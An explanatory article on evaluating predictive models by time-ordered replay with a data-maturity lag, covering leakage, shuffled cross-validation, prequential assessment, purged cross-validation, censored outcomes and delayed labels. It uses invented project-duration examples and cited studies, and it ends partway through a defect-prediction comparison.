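# Time-ordered backtesting with a data-maturity lag, and testing whether a model improves as its record grows

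## Models that learn from a growing record, and why shuffled tests mislead

Many predictive models learn from a record that grows case by case, such as a lender's loans, a hospital's admissions or a software company's projects. Each case needs a prediction when it opens, but the model cannot learn from its outcome until months or years later. Time-ordered backtesting evaluates such a model on past data. For each of a series of past dates, the evaluator fits the model using only information available by then and scores its predictions against what happened afterwards. The more common test shuffles the cases first, and with this kind of record it can misrepresent how well the model would have performed in use.

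### A company that predicts how long its projects will take

Suppose a company wants to predict, on the day a project starts, how many months it will last. The company has a record of what it knew at the start of every earlier project (team size, client and kind of work) and how many months each one took. It fits a model to this record and uses the model to make the prediction. When the project ends, the company adds its duration to the record and refits the model.

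Each project is a *case*, which has inputs known at the start and an outcome known later. The *prediction date* is the day the model must predict the outcome, here the day the project starts. The *availability date* is the first day the outcome could be known, here the day the project finishes, or later if the paperwork is slow. The *training set* is the group of cases the company uses to fit the model. Five invented projects, all starting and finishing on the first of a month, show how these dates overlap.

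| Project | Prediction date (start) | Availability date (finish) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 2021 | July 2021 | 6 months |
| B | March 2021 | March 2022 | 12 months |
| C | June 2021 | October 2021 | 4 months |
| D | September 2021 | June 2022 | 9 months |
| E | January 2022 | September 2022 | 8 months |

When project D started, the company had begun three earlier projects but knew the outcome of only one, A, which had taken six months. B and C were still running.

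The evaluator has to fix the prediction date without using the outcome. In *Leveraging Clinical Time-Series Data for Prediction*, Sherman, Gurm and colleagues (2018) predicted deaths in hospital from intensive-care records. One model made its prediction 12 hours after admission, and the other 24 hours before the patient died or went home, a time nobody could have known in advance. Testing on examples that were also timed backward from the outcome gave very high scores. On test sets that mimicked real use, the model trained from the time of admission did better. Its chance of ranking a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived was 0.882, against 0.831 for the model trained by counting back from the outcome. The company would make the same mistake if it tested its model on predictions dated "three months before completion".

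Inputs also need to be limited to what would be known when the prediction is made. Shepperd (2025), in *Estimating software project effort using analogies*, looks back on a 1997 study of software projects in which he and Chris Schofield followed a "no peeking" rule. They left out the number of lines of code, which strongly predicts a project's effort, because a company rarely knows it until the project is nearly over.

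An *error* measures how far a prediction fell from the outcome. If the model predicts 10 months for B and B takes 12, the absolute error is 2 months and the squared error is 4. Squaring gives large misses extra weight, so one six-month miss (36) counts for more than three two-month misses combined (12). For models that predict a probability instead of a number of months, the usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 0.8 that D will finish within a year scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if D does so and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower is better for all three measures, and evaluators usually average them over many cases.

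*Leakage* is the use, in training or prediction, of information that would not have been available on the prediction date. Kaufman and colleagues (2012), in *Leakage in data mining*, define it more generally as any information about the target that the modeller could not legitimately have had. Their remedy starts with data management and then keeps the data the model learns from strictly separate from what it predicts. The problem is widespread. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, collected surveys from 17 fields that together found errors in 329 papers, 11 of them in software engineering. They also re-examined several papers on predicting civil wars that had reported that complex machine-learning models far outperformed older statistical ones. Because of leakage, none of those results could be reproduced.

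*Drift* is a change over time in the inputs or in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Awad and Sengar (2026), in *When Does Oversampling Help?*, give the usual names for the two kinds. "Virtual" drift is a change in the inputs alone. For example, the company may start to win smaller contracts. "Real" drift is a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, and it can make a fitted model wrong. For example, the company may adopt a tool that lets a team of five finish in six months what used to take nine.

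### What shuffling lets into the training set

The standard test of a predictive model is k-fold cross-validation. The evaluator shuffles the cases and divides them into k groups of about equal size, where k is often five or ten. The model trains on all but one group and predicts the cases in that group, and the evaluator repeats this until every group has been predicted. The average error over all the predictions is the estimate of accuracy. In the extreme version, leave-one-out, each group holds a single case. The procedure uses scarce data efficiently, and it is sound when the cases are independent and come from an unchanging source.

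When leave-one-out predicts project D, the model trains on A, B, C and E. E started four months after the company needed the prediction for D. If the company bought its new tool in December 2021, E's eight-month duration already reflects the tool's effect, so training on E lets that effect influence a prediction that had to be made in September. B and C started before D, so training on all projects with earlier start dates would include them. But neither had finished by 1 September 2021, so nobody could have known then that B would take twelve months and C four. A proper test of D would train only on A.

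Software engineers have measured how much this matters in practice, using data much like the company's. In *Realistic Assessment of Software Effort Estimation Models*, Sigweni, Shepperd and Turchi (2016) took two old collections of software projects and estimated each project's effort by analogy with similar ones. They tested the estimates first by leave-one-out, then with a training set that started at three projects and grew in order of completion. On 77 Canadian projects, the mean absolute error was 2,456 person-hours in time order and 2,160 by leave-one-out. On 406 Finnish projects, it was 3,920 in time order and 2,646 by leave-one-out. Leave-one-out made the error look 12% smaller on the Canadian projects, a difference that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047), and about a third smaller on the Finnish ones, where the evidence was much stronger.

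Not all of that gap comes from knowledge of the future. Leave-one-out also trains on nearly the whole collection every time, while the time-ordered test had to predict its early projects from a handful. This matches real use, since the company would have had only a handful at that stage, but it means the gap doesn't measure leakage alone. There is also a bias in the other direction. Sigweni and colleagues sorted projects by completion date and let each one train the model for the next to finish, so a project that ended halfway through the target project could still help to predict it. *Investigating the use of duration-based moving windows to improve software effort prediction* (Lokan and Mendes, 2014) describes the stricter rule of training only on projects completed before the new one started.

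Other results are mixed. Sigweni and colleagues cite another study by Lokan and Mendes, larger and more complex, in which taking dates into account made no difference. MacDonell and Shepperd (2010), in *Data accumulation and software effort prediction*, found that ignoring time gave unreliable estimates, though they studied only sixteen projects from one organisation. They also pointed out that ignoring time could bias results in either direction. A model may look too good because it has access to the whole data set, or worse than it should because it makes no use of the order of events.

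Studies outside software have found similar results. In *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019) compared ways of estimating a model's future error. Cross-validation could be used safely on artificial series whose statistical properties stayed constant. On 62 real series, many of which changed over time, methods that kept the order of events gave the most accurate estimates. *On the (Mis)Use of Machine Learning with Panel Data* (2024) looks at records of many units followed over several years. Models with temporal leakage scored well above those without it, and the gap could widen sharply when there was an unexpected shock, as in the results for 2009. A shuffled test can therefore overstate a model's performance most in the years when prediction was hard.

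A random split and a split by date sometimes give nearly the same result. Stanford MS&E 125's *Backtesting and Time Series Validation*, a course chapter, predicts the next day's air quality in Los Angeles. The average error was 15.4 points on the air-quality index with a random split and 16.4 with a split by date, though the share of variation explained was slightly better with the split by date. The two splits tested different days, so even this small gap is hard to interpret. The chapter still rejects the random split because nobody could have used a model that way. *bioLeak* (2026), which presents software for detecting leakage, makes the general point that an evaluation is meaningful only when the data split matches the model's intended task.

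### Judging a forecaster on the forecasts it made

The alternative goes back to the statistician Philip Dawid, who called it the "prequential" approach, from "predictive" and "sequential", in *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984). Dawid and Vovk, in *Prequential probability*, describe it as turning any method of inference into a forecasting system, having it repeatedly forecast one step ahead, and judging the method by how well those forecasts did.

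*Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, a set of lecture slides by Dawid, describes a forecaster who has seen the first *i* values of a sequence and forecasts the next. That value then appears, *i* goes up by one, and the forecaster forecasts again. The whole sequence of forecasts is compared with the whole sequence of outcomes only at the end. One rule, "No peeping", requires each forecast to come before its outcome. Another, which Dawid calls the weak prequential principle, says the assessment may depend only on the forecasts the system actually made and the outcomes that occurred, not on how it might have behaved on some other sequence.

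Under Dawid's principle, the company should not count the error of a forecast for project D made by refitting the model today on the full record. However accurate that forecast is, it was not available in September 2021. A replay of the past does not follow the principle exactly, because the company may have issued no forecast for D. The replay reconstructs the forecast that a given procedure would have issued, and it becomes less reliable if the evaluator lets later knowledge into the procedure.

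Cross-validation and prequential assessment both keep each case out of the training set for its own prediction. *Prequential Analysis*, the abstract of a NIPS tutorial, points out that cross-validation still lets two cases help predict each other. Prequential assessment does not allow this, which removes an indirect source of over-optimism. The abstract recommends the approach even for data with no natural order.

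Dawid's scheme assumes that each outcome appears before the next forecast is due, an assumption the company cannot meet. Researchers on data streams, where cases arrive continuously, adopted the scheme as "test-then-train" evaluation, in which the model predicts each case and then immediately learns from it. Awad and Sengar object that outcomes rarely arrive so promptly, and give the example of card fraud, which is discovered only when a customer disputes the charge. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, add that the delay is often uncertain. A replay of the company's record therefore needs a *maturity lag*, the time that must pass after a case's prediction date before its outcome is treated as known.

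### Accuracy in use, and improvement with the record

An evaluator can use such a replay to find out how accurate the model would have been if the company had used it all along, and whether its accuracy improved as the record grew.

The average error over the replay mostly shows how accurate the model is, but it needs a baseline for comparison, because a miss of three months may be good or poor depending on how hard the projects are to predict. In the Los Angeles example, the model missed by 16.4 points on average, slightly worse than the 16.1 from repeating the previous day's value. The company could use a similarly simple baseline, such as the mean duration of all projects finished so far.

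Improvement is harder to establish, because an average doesn't show whether the error rose or fell. The average is three months whether the error fell steadily from five months to one or rose steadily from one to five. The evaluator has to keep the errors in order of prediction date and look for a fall. Even a clear fall may not mean that the model improved. The calendar fixes the order of the cases, and *Online Machine Learning in Big Data Streams* (2018) points out that this order is not independent of what the cases are like. Suppose the company's model always misses by one month on small projects and by four on large ones. If large projects drop from half of the work to a fifth, the average error falls from 2.5 months to 1.6, although the model has learned nothing. Virtual drift of this kind may not harm the model, but it can mislead the evaluator. Prati and de Faria describe the same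 effect in classification, where several common scores change whenever one class becomes rarer, even if the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same.

In the air-quality data for the second half of 2023, a change of season looks like a model improving as its record grows. The Stanford MS&E 125 chapter refits its model at the start of every month of 2023 on all earlier days, so the training set only grows. The average miss was 9.3 points in January, 6.8 in March and 27.6 in July, when pollution was far worse. It then fell every month, to 13.6 in December. The error halved after July because the seasons changed, and the model was no better in December than it had been in January.

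Shepperd and Schofield (1997) had no completion dates, so they added projects to the training set in random order and repeated this three times. On both data sets, accuracy rose with the number of projects and began to settle at about ten. Random order spreads easy and hard projects evenly over the run, so the rise is reasonable evidence that more cases help the method. It cannot show that the company's predictions improved from one year to the next, since old projects may have lost their relevance as quickly as new ones came in. To test that, the evaluator has to keep the errors in date order and allow for chance and for the tendency of neighbouring errors to be similar. A comparison on the same cases also helps, for instance with a frozen model that is fitted once on the early record and never updated. If the frozen model's error falls just as fast, the growth of the record did not cause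 the improvement.

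## The replay procedure, step by step

To run a time-ordered replay, the evaluator needs each case's inputs, prediction date, availability date and outcome. The procedure has eight steps.

1. Sort the cases by prediction date.
2. Set a minimum number of training cases, and fix the rules for fitting the model.
3. Go to the first prediction date on which at least that many cases are admissible, meaning that the company would have known their outcomes by then.
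4. Assemble the training set from the admissible cases.
5. Fit the model on that training set, including any scaling, selection of inputs and choice of settings.
6. Predict the new case from its inputs, and store the prediction with its date and the size of the training set.
7. Move to the next prediction date and repeat from step 4.
8. At the end, compare each stored prediction with its outcome and arrange the errors in order of prediction date.

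In this example, the model predicts the mean duration of the projects in its training set, which consists of invented projects and must contain at least one. No project had finished when A, B and C started, so they get no prediction. When D started, only A had finished, so the model predicts 6 months. D took 9 months, so the error is 3 months. When E started, A and C had finished, so the model predicts 5 months. E took 8 months, so the error is also 3 months. Scoring comes last because nobody could have scored the prediction for D until June 2022, five months after the company needed the prediction for E. Leave-one-out would have predicted 7.5 months for D and 7.75 for E, with errors of 1.5 and 0.25 months.

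### One case at a time, in blocks or by year

In test-then-train, the data-stream version of the replay, the evaluator usually updates the model with each new case instead of refitting it from scratch. Haug, Tramountani and Kasneci (2022), in *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams*, note that testing on every case gives a more pessimistic estimate than testing at intervals on held-out cases, because it includes the poor predictions the model made when it had seen very little data. To reduce this effect, stream researchers often average only the recent errors (a sliding window) or give old errors less and less weight (a fading factor). Both methods are suited to measuring how accurate the model is now, but an evaluator testing whether it has improved needs all the early errors at full weight.

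These details can change the result substantially. Haug and colleagues compared the accuracy that five papers reported for the same decision-tree method. On one data set, the reported accuracy ranged from 66.8% to 80.3%, which they attributed partly to different ways of running the test.

When outcomes arrive late, cases can be held in a buffer until their outcomes appear and then used to test and retrain the model, as *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) describes. But by the time a case is tested, the model may have learned from many others. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) distinguishes the initial prediction, made when a case arrives, from periodic predictions made while the case is pending and a final one made when the outcome appears. Project B would get its initial prediction in March 2021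 and its final one in March 2022, after A and C had both finished. The company had to plan with the initial prediction, so a replay should score that one.

The evaluator can also work in blocks, having the model predict every case in a block before it learns from any of them. *Adaptation Strategies for Automated Machine Learning on Evolving Data* (2020) uses blocks because they avoid penalizing a method for early mistakes and make training time easier to measure. Cerqueira and colleagues also tried leaving out a block between the training and test blocks to make the two more independent.

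Bosu, MacDonell and Whigham (2020), in *Testing the Stationarity Assumption in Software Effort Estimation Datasets*, use one-year blocks because two of their three software project datasets give only the year each project finished. They start with the projects completed in the first year and add further years if there are too few projects to fit a regression. They check whether the variables are roughly normally distributed, take logarithms if not, fit the regression, predict the effort of the next year's projects, and calculate the accuracy. Then they add that year to the training set and repeat until the last year.

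With only completion years, this procedure can leak in the same way as the completion-order test of Sigweni and colleagues, because a test project may have started before some of the training projects ended. The third collection, from Computer Sciences Corporation, included start dates, so the researchers could test only projects that started after the last training project finished. This prevents the leak but excludes projects that took much more than a year, since a test project had to start and finish within roughly one calendar year. If long projects are harder to predict, the measured error will be too low. A case-by-case replay avoids both problems because each project gets its own training set on its own start date.

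### How often to refit, and on which cases

The minimum in step 2 has to be large enough to fit the model. Bosu and colleagues require at least two more projects than there are explanatory variables. With project size and type as inputs, that means four projects, one more than the number of coefficients in the regression. A regression fitted to only four projects can make very large errors, and the drop from those early errors can make the model seem to have learned a lot. A larger minimum gives steadier early predictions but leaves fewer cases to test.

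Refitting the model for every case most closely matches a company that always uses its latest data. This can take a lot of computation for large models, so evaluation software often allows longer intervals. *An Infra-Structure for Performance Estimation and Experimental Comparison of Predictive Models* (Torgo, 2015) describes a package with an adjustable interval. The package refits for every new test case by default, but in an example with daily stock-market returns it refits after every 30 cases.

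Longer intervals between refits sometimes reduce accuracy only slightly. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, tested ten models on two large sets of retail sales, on schedules ranging from weekly refitting to none during a year of tests. Without refitting, point-forecast error generally rose by less than 5%, while computing time fell by up to about 90%. Forecasts of the range of likely sales worsened more clearly on one data set. Zanotti attributes the small loss to stable demand. The models also began with a great deal of data, including at least two years of daily sales for each of 28,298 Walmart series, so another year added relatively little, whereas a company with twenty finished projects has more to gain from the next ten.

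If the evaluator refits at intervals, the refit dates matter too. *KellyBoost* (2026), which presents a method for building investment portfolios, refits every 21 trading days and counts the dates backwards from the end of the data. A schedule counted from the start could leave the last decision up to 20 trading days out of date. All predictions between two refits share one training set, so the training-set size to store in step 6 is the size at the most recent refit, even if more outcomes have come in since.

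The evaluator also has to decide which admissible cases to train on. Suppose 30 cases are admissible at the first prediction and 80 at a later one. A growing window trains on all 30 and later on all 80. A moving window of 30 trains on cases 1 to 30 and later on cases 51 to 80. A frozen model trains on cases 1 to 30 and makes both predictions without refitting. Torgo's package can run all three on the same data.

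A moving window drops cases that may be out of date. Another option is to keep old cases but give them less weight. In one weighting scheme that Bosu and colleagues tried, with the range set to five years, a project that finished two years before the target year counts 60% as much as one from the target year.

A moving window keeps the amount of training data fixed, which also makes different years easier to compare. For this reason, *Calibration Bets on the Past* (2026), a study of financial forecasting, trains on seven years of data for every test year from 2018 to 2025. But a fixed amount of data removes the effect of a growing record, which is what a test for learning needs to measure. The growing window is therefore the main design for that test, with the moving window and the frozen model as comparisons.

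### Repeating every fitted choice at each step

At each step, the company has to use only that step's training set to prepare the data and choose the model's settings, as well as to fit its coefficients. For example, if it rescales team size so that the average is zero, it has to calculate that average from the training set, because the whole record includes projects that had not yet started. The same applies to filling in missing values, selecting inputs and choosing *hyperparameters*, which are settings fixed before fitting, such as how many similar projects an analogy method should use.

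Some of these mistakes matter much more than others. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, ran clean and leaky versions of the same test on 2,047 data sets and compared their AUC. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. Scaling on the full data changed the AUC by at most 0.005, while choosing among models by their test results raised it by about 0.04.

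Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, found a similar pattern in 600 paired comparisons. Scaling on the full data made almost no difference, while selecting inputs before the split added 0.019. Replacing each category with its average outcome before the split added 0.024, even though the categories were random and carried no information. The company would do the same if, before the split, it replaced each client's name with the average duration of that client's projects. The false gain is largest for rare categories. In a further test, it was 0.059 with about two cases per category and 0.006 with fifty.

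Roth and Sharma both measured these effects with shuffled splits. Their results for scaling may therefore not hold under drift, when the average of the full record can differ a lot from the average so far.

Selecting inputs early does the most harm when there are many inputs and few cases, as there often are at the start of a replay. Gogas (2026), in *4Cast Lab*, gives an extreme example with 80 cases and 120 pure-noise inputs. Selecting the inputs once, on all the training data, gave a cross-validated AUC of 0.77 for a model with no predictive ability. Repeating the selection inside each fold gave 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

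Choosing hyperparameters once, on an early period that is never used for testing, takes less computation than retuning them repeatedly and also avoids leakage. *KellyBoost* chooses its settings on data from 2003 to 2012 and measures performance from 2013 to July 2026. However, settings that suit 30 cases may be wrong for 300, so in a test of learning, a model with fixed settings may improve less than one that the company retunes as the record grows.

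Running several complete replays and reporting the best one reintroduces the leak, because it uses test results to choose the model. Gogas simulated random walks, series in which the best forecast of the next value is the last value. Picking the best of ten models by its test results led to a false claim of success in 32% of the simulated data sets.

### The trade between training size and coverage

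A replay tests its first cases with very small training sets, or else leaves them untested. Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, proves that no way of splitting the data can avoid this without training on the future. For a record of *T* cases in time order, Li defines three fractions:

- α is the size of the smallest training set that the evaluator uses, divided by *T*.
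- β is the number of cases that the evaluator tests, divided by *T*.
- Λ measures the use of future data. For each test case, count the later cases in the training set of the model that predicts it. Λ is the largest such count, divided by *T*.

Every scheme then satisfies

α + β ≤ 1 + Λ.

To prove the inequality, let *p* be the position of the earliest test case. All βT test cases lie at *p* or later, so at most (1 − β)T cases come before *p*. The model that predicts case *p* trains on at least αT cases. Even if it uses every case before *p*, at least αT − (1 − β)T of its training cases must come from after *p*. Dividing by *T* gives Λ ≥ α + β − 1, which is the same inequality rearranged. The proof makes no assumptions about the model or the cases.

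If *T* = 100 and the company wants to test the last 60 cases, the earliest test case is number 41, which has 40 cases before it. A replay trains on those 40, so α = 0.4, β = 0.6 and Λ = 0, and the two sides of the inequality are equal. If the company requires at least 80 training cases for every prediction, the model for case 41 must be trained on at least 40 later cases, so Λ is at least 0.4. Five-fold cross-validation with unshuffled blocks tests all 100 cases with 80 training cases each, and it predicts cases 1 to 20 by training only on cases 21 to 100, so α = 0.8, β = 1 and Λ = 0.8.

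In a replay Λ is always zero, so α + β can't exceed 1. Starting earlier tests more cases but makes the first training sets smaller. Late outcomes tighten the limit further. If each outcome takes *H* steps to appear, the evaluator must leave a gap of *H* cases before the first test case, and the bound becomes

α + β ≤ 1 − H/T.

Suppose the company starts ten projects a year and waits a year for each outcome, so *H* = 10. When case 41 starts, cases 31 to 40 are still pending. The model can train only on the first 30, and α falls from 0.4 to 0.3 while β stays at 0.6. Li's *H* is the same for every case, but real projects finish at different times, so this only approximates the company's situation.

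Without the lag, the 60 predictions in the example use between 40 and 99 training cases, about 70 on average, while today's model trains on all 100. If more cases help the model, the average error over the replay will be higher than the error of today's model. Li adds that such a test can favour simple models, since complex ones often need more data to do well.

This biases an estimate of today's model's accuracy, but the range from 40 to 99 is the useful part of the data for testing whether the model improves. Li recommends reporting the error at each training size instead of a single average, and a test for learning needs the same breakdown.

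### Future data does most harm when it is close

Λ measures how much future data a scheme uses, but Li shows that the amount matters less than how far away in time that data is. Li simulates 3,000 days of investment returns as pure noise. Each day's outcome is the sum of the next 20 days' returns. The model takes four moving averages of past returns as inputs, finds the day with the most similar inputs, and predicts that day's outcome. No method can predict these outcomes, so the correlation between predictions and outcomes should be zero.

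| Test | Reported correlation (true value 0) |
|---|---|
| Shuffled 5-fold | +0.318 |
| Unshuffled 5-fold, in blocks | +0.004 |
| Replay with a 20-day gap | +0.017 |

The replay's result is not clearly different from zero, since its standard error is 0.015. Both kinds of cross-validation train on the same amount of future data, but only the shuffled one shows skill that does not exist. With shuffling, the training set usually contains the day just before or just after the test day. The model picks one of these neighbours because its moving averages are almost the same as the test day's. The neighbour's outcome shares 19 of its 20 daily returns with the test day's outcome, so the model in effect copies most of the answer. With unshuffled blocks, only test days near the edge of a block have such close neighbours in the training set.

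Li then removed the training days closest to each test day. The correlation was 0.34 with none removed, 0.13 with two days removed on each side, 0.07 with four and 0.01 with ten, and it reached zero by about fourteen.

A general bound limits the bias from training on future data to at most 2*M* × *D*(δ). Here δ is the number of steps from a test case to the nearest later case in its training set, and *M* is the largest possible size of the loss. *D*(δ) measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly everything at least δ steps after a given moment depends on everything up to that moment. If this dependence fades quickly, distant future data adds little bias. But any scheme that uses future data has some test case with δ no larger than (1 − α)T. In a record of T = 100 cases with training sets of at least 80 (α = 0.8), some of the future data must lie within 20 cases of a test case.

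The simulated returns behave the same way throughout, so the good result for unshuffled blocks is not evidence that they work on a record with drift. If a model trains on later projects, its training data includes the effect of the company's new tool, however wide the gap between training and test projects.

### Purged cross-validation with an embargo

*Purged cross-validation*, a method from finance, divides the record into time-ordered blocks and tests the model on each in turn, training it on data from before and after that block. *Purging* removes training cases whose outcomes cover some of the same period as the outcomes in the test block. An *embargo* removes a further stretch of data after the test block, leaving a gap before the later training cases. *Learning Financial Networks with High-frequency Trade Data* (2022), for example, removed five days of data on each side of the test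 block.

The method has the advantage of testing the whole record while still giving every model a large training set. In Li's noise experiment, it gave a correlation of 0.000. A replay tests only part of the record, and its early models are weak, so its average can be a poor guide for choosing between two models. *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* (2025) reports that a comparison by Arian and colleagues favoured a version of purged cross-validation for limiting overfitting, although the replay remains the industry standard for realistic simulations of trading.

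The bias is small when the dependence between cases fades quickly and the process does not change. If dependence shrinks exponentially over a typical time τ, an embargo of 3τ leaves about 5% of it (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). Li advises gaps of *H* plus two or three times τ. This works well with 3,000 days and *H* = 20, because five-fold cross-validation with a 20-day embargo loses at most 60 of its 2,400 training days in each fold. For the company's 100 projects, with *H* = 10 and an embargo of 5, the middle folds each lose 25 of their 80 training cases. A longer lag would soon leave little to train on.

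The two methods can work together. *KellyBoost* uses purging and an embargo to choose its settings on the early data, then runs a replay on later data to measure performance. It treats the choice of settings and the measurement of performance as separate questions, and never uses the result of one to answer the other.

Purged cross-validation can't test whether the company's model improved as its record grew. In a five-fold version on 100 cases, the models for case 10 and case 90 both train on about 80 cases, minus the few that purging and the embargo remove. The model for case 10 trains only on later cases. A smaller error for case 90 than for case 10 therefore can't be due to the growth of the record.

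## The maturity rule for training cases

To decide consistently which cases are admissible for training, the evaluator needs an exact rule. Let *s* be a case's prediction date and *a* its availability date. On a later prediction date *t*, the *maturity rule* admits the case to training only if

a ≤ t.

The delay between *s* and *a* usually varies from case to case. If the evaluator instead sets one maturity lag *H* for all cases, the rule becomes

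s + H ≤ t.

Li uses this form because "index order is not information order". Both forms admit an outcome that becomes known on day *t*. If the record gives only the day, and the prediction may have been made before the outcome was known, a strict inequality is safer.

The rule covers the value of an outcome as well as its date, because some recorded outcomes change. For example, software is recorded as sound until someone finds a fault in it. The evaluator has to train on the outcome as recorded on day *t*, written *y(t)*, even if the record has since changed.

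### Why sorting by start date is not enough

Suppose the company has started six more projects, with months counted from a fixed date. A new project starts in month 30, and the model predicts its duration by averaging the durations of the projects in the training set.

| Project | Start | Finish | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1 | 8 | 7 months |
| G | 5 | 21 | 16 months |
| H | 9 | 15 | 6 months |
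| I | 14 | 33 | 19 months |
| J | 20 | 24 | 4 months |
| K | 26 | 29 | 3 months |

All six projects started before month 30, so an evaluator who sorts by start date trains on all six and predicts 9.2 months. That figure includes the 19 months of project I, which was still running in month 30. The mistake is easy to make because every row in today's record is complete, and nothing marks project I as unfinished at that time. Under the maturity rule, the training set depends on how the evaluator sets the availability date.

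| Rule | Training projects in month 30 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Started earlier (leaks) | F, G, H, I, J, K | 9.2 months |
| Outcome has arrived | F, G, H, J, K | 7.2 months |
| Fixed lag of 18 months | F, G, H | 9.7 months |

Published rules for time-ordered tests often concern only the order of the cases. *TESSERACT* (2024), a paper on testing detectors of malicious Android apps, requires every training app to be older than every test app. This rule does not limit when anyone learned which training apps were malicious.

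### Admission on arrival favours fast outcomes

The simplest version of the rule admits each case on the day its outcome arrives. In month 30 this gives five projects with a mean duration of 7.2 months, two months below the mean of all six. The missing project is the longest. The rule tends to leave out slow projects because, among projects that start together, the quick ones finish first, so the slow ones are over-represented among those still running. Project K, which started in month 26, is in the training set only because it took four months or less.

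The company would have had the same five outcomes in month 30, so this bias is not leakage, and a replay that reproduces it shows correctly how the model would have performed. But the bias complicates a test for improvement because it shrinks as the record grows.

Suppose the company starts two projects every month from month 1, one lasting 4 months and the other 20, so the true mean is 12 months. A model predicts the mean length of the projects that have finished. By month 30, 26 short projects and 10 long ones have finished, so it predicts 8.4 months. It predicts 10.7 by month 60 and 11.4 by month 120. Between months 30 and 120, its average squared error on each new pair of projects falls from 76.6 to 64.4. Its average absolute error stays at 8 months, because the two errors add up to 16 months for any prediction between 4 and 20. The predictions improve only because unfinished projects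 make up a smaller share of the record as it grows. With a fixed lag of 20 months, the model would have predicted 12 from the start.

A moving window can make the bias permanent. In month 120, the 20 finished projects with the latest start dates are 18 short ones and 2 long ones, and their mean duration is 5.6 months. The 20 with the latest finish dates are 10 of each, with a mean of 12 months. Choosing by finish date therefore removes the bias here, but only while the company starts projects at a steady rate. The long projects in that window also began 16 months earlier than the short ones.

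### A fixed lag, and cases that outlast it

With a fixed lag of 18 months, the evaluator admits only projects that started by month 12. That leaves F, G and H, with a mean of 9.7 months. J and K have finished, but the evaluator excludes them for now because slower projects of the same age could not yet be in the training set. Projects that start together enter the training set together, so fast projects are no more likely to be included than slow ones, as long as nearly all projects finish within the lag.

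The maturity rule makes the training set smaller and older. It has three projects instead of five, and the newest started 21 months before the prediction. If the company changed its methods in month 15, the training data don't reflect the change. With only three projects, it is partly luck that 9.7 is so close to 9.2. A longer lag makes the training set even smaller and older, while a shorter one brings back some of the bias.

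Some projects outlast the lag. Project I started in month 14, so s + H ≤ t first holds in month 32, but the project finishes only in month 33. Statisticians call such an outcome *censored*, meaning that they know only a limit for it, here that it is at least 18 months. The evaluator has several options in month 32:

- Using the final 19 months would be leakage.
- Leaving project I out keeps the mean at 9.7 months, when the true mean of the four projects is 12.0. This brings back the bias toward fast outcomes.
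- Counting it as 18 months gives a mean of 11.75, which is slightly too low but much closer.
- Changing the question to "will the project finish within 18 months?" removes the problem, because the lag settles the answer for every project. Here three of the four did.

*Survival analysis*, the branch of statistics that deals with censored outcomes, can use "at least 18 months" directly, as well as cases that have not reached the lag. By month 30, project I had run for 16 months. Counting it at 16 raises the mean from 7.2 months for the five finished projects to 8.7 months for all six.

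Censoring also affects the scoring, because near the end of the record the only recent projects with outcomes are the fast ones. If the evaluator scores those and drops the rest, the last part of the error series consists of short projects, and a model that does badly on long ones will seem to have improved. The replay should therefore stop early enough that nearly all its test cases have matured by the end of the record.

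### Bad outcomes at once, good ones after a wait

Some good outcomes are never confirmed on a particular day. In just-in-time defect prediction, a model flags changes to a program that are likely to contain a fault when programmers submit them. Cabral, Minku and colleagues point out in *Class Imbalance Evolution and Verification Latency in Just-in-Time Software Defect Prediction* that a change becomes known as faulty when somebody finds the fault, but no event proves that a change is clean, and developers only grow more confident that it is as time passes. In the ten open-source projects in the study, some faults took as long as 11.5 years to be found.

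Their solution is a mixed rule with a waiting time *W*. On day *t*, the label (the usual word in classification for a recorded outcome) is:

- faulty, if somebody has found a fault by *t*;
- clean, if nobody has and s + W ≤ t;
- pending otherwise, in which case the model does not train on the change.

A label can also change after the wait. *IRJIT* (2022), which presents a method for this kind of prediction, includes changes that were first labeled clean and later proved faulty. A replay must label such a change clean from the end of the wait until the day somebody found the fault, and faulty from then on.

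The mixed rule lets a model learn from recent faults, which are rare and valuable, without waiting for other changes of the same age to mature. But it adds bad outcomes to the training set sooner than good ones. Suppose a lender makes 100 loans a month, and 5% of them default, at times spread evenly over the 12 months after the loan is made. The lender counts a default at once and a good loan after 12 months. After two years, the training set contains all 1,200 loans from the first year, including 60 defaults, but only the 30 or so loans from the second year that have already defaulted. Defaults therefore make up 90 of the 1,230 loans, or 7.3%, so the model will predict too many defaults. This bias also shrinks as the record grows, and the lender can correct it by estimating the default rate from loans more than a year old.

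### How much of the measured accuracy depends on later labels

Tan (2015), in *Online Defect Prediction for Imbalanced Data*, compared ordinary cross-validation with time-ordered tests on seven software projects, one from the network company Cisco and six open source. Each case was a set of edits to one file, and it counted as faulty if a later bug fix deleted or altered a line those edits had introduced. The inputs included the author and size of the edits, the words in them and the structure of the code.

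An example in the thesis shows how the labels leak. Programmers submit ten changes in order, C1 to C10. C5 contains a fault, and C7 repairs it. The model has to predict whether C6 is faulty on the day it is submitted, when C7 does not yet exist and nobody knows about the fault in C5. If the model trains on C5 at all, it has to use the incorrect label "clean". Cross-validation takes the label from today's record and trains on C5 as faulty. A test that trained only on C1 to C5 would have the same leak if it used today's labels.

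*Precision* is the share of flagged changes that are faulty, and *recall* is the share of faulty changes that the model flags. Tan tested the same decision-tree method both ways.

| Project | Precision, 10-fold | Precision, time order | Recall, 10-fold | Recall, time order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | 55.5% | 18.5% | 12.3% | 13.6% |
| Linux | 59.0% | 38.9% | 49.0% | 4.0% |
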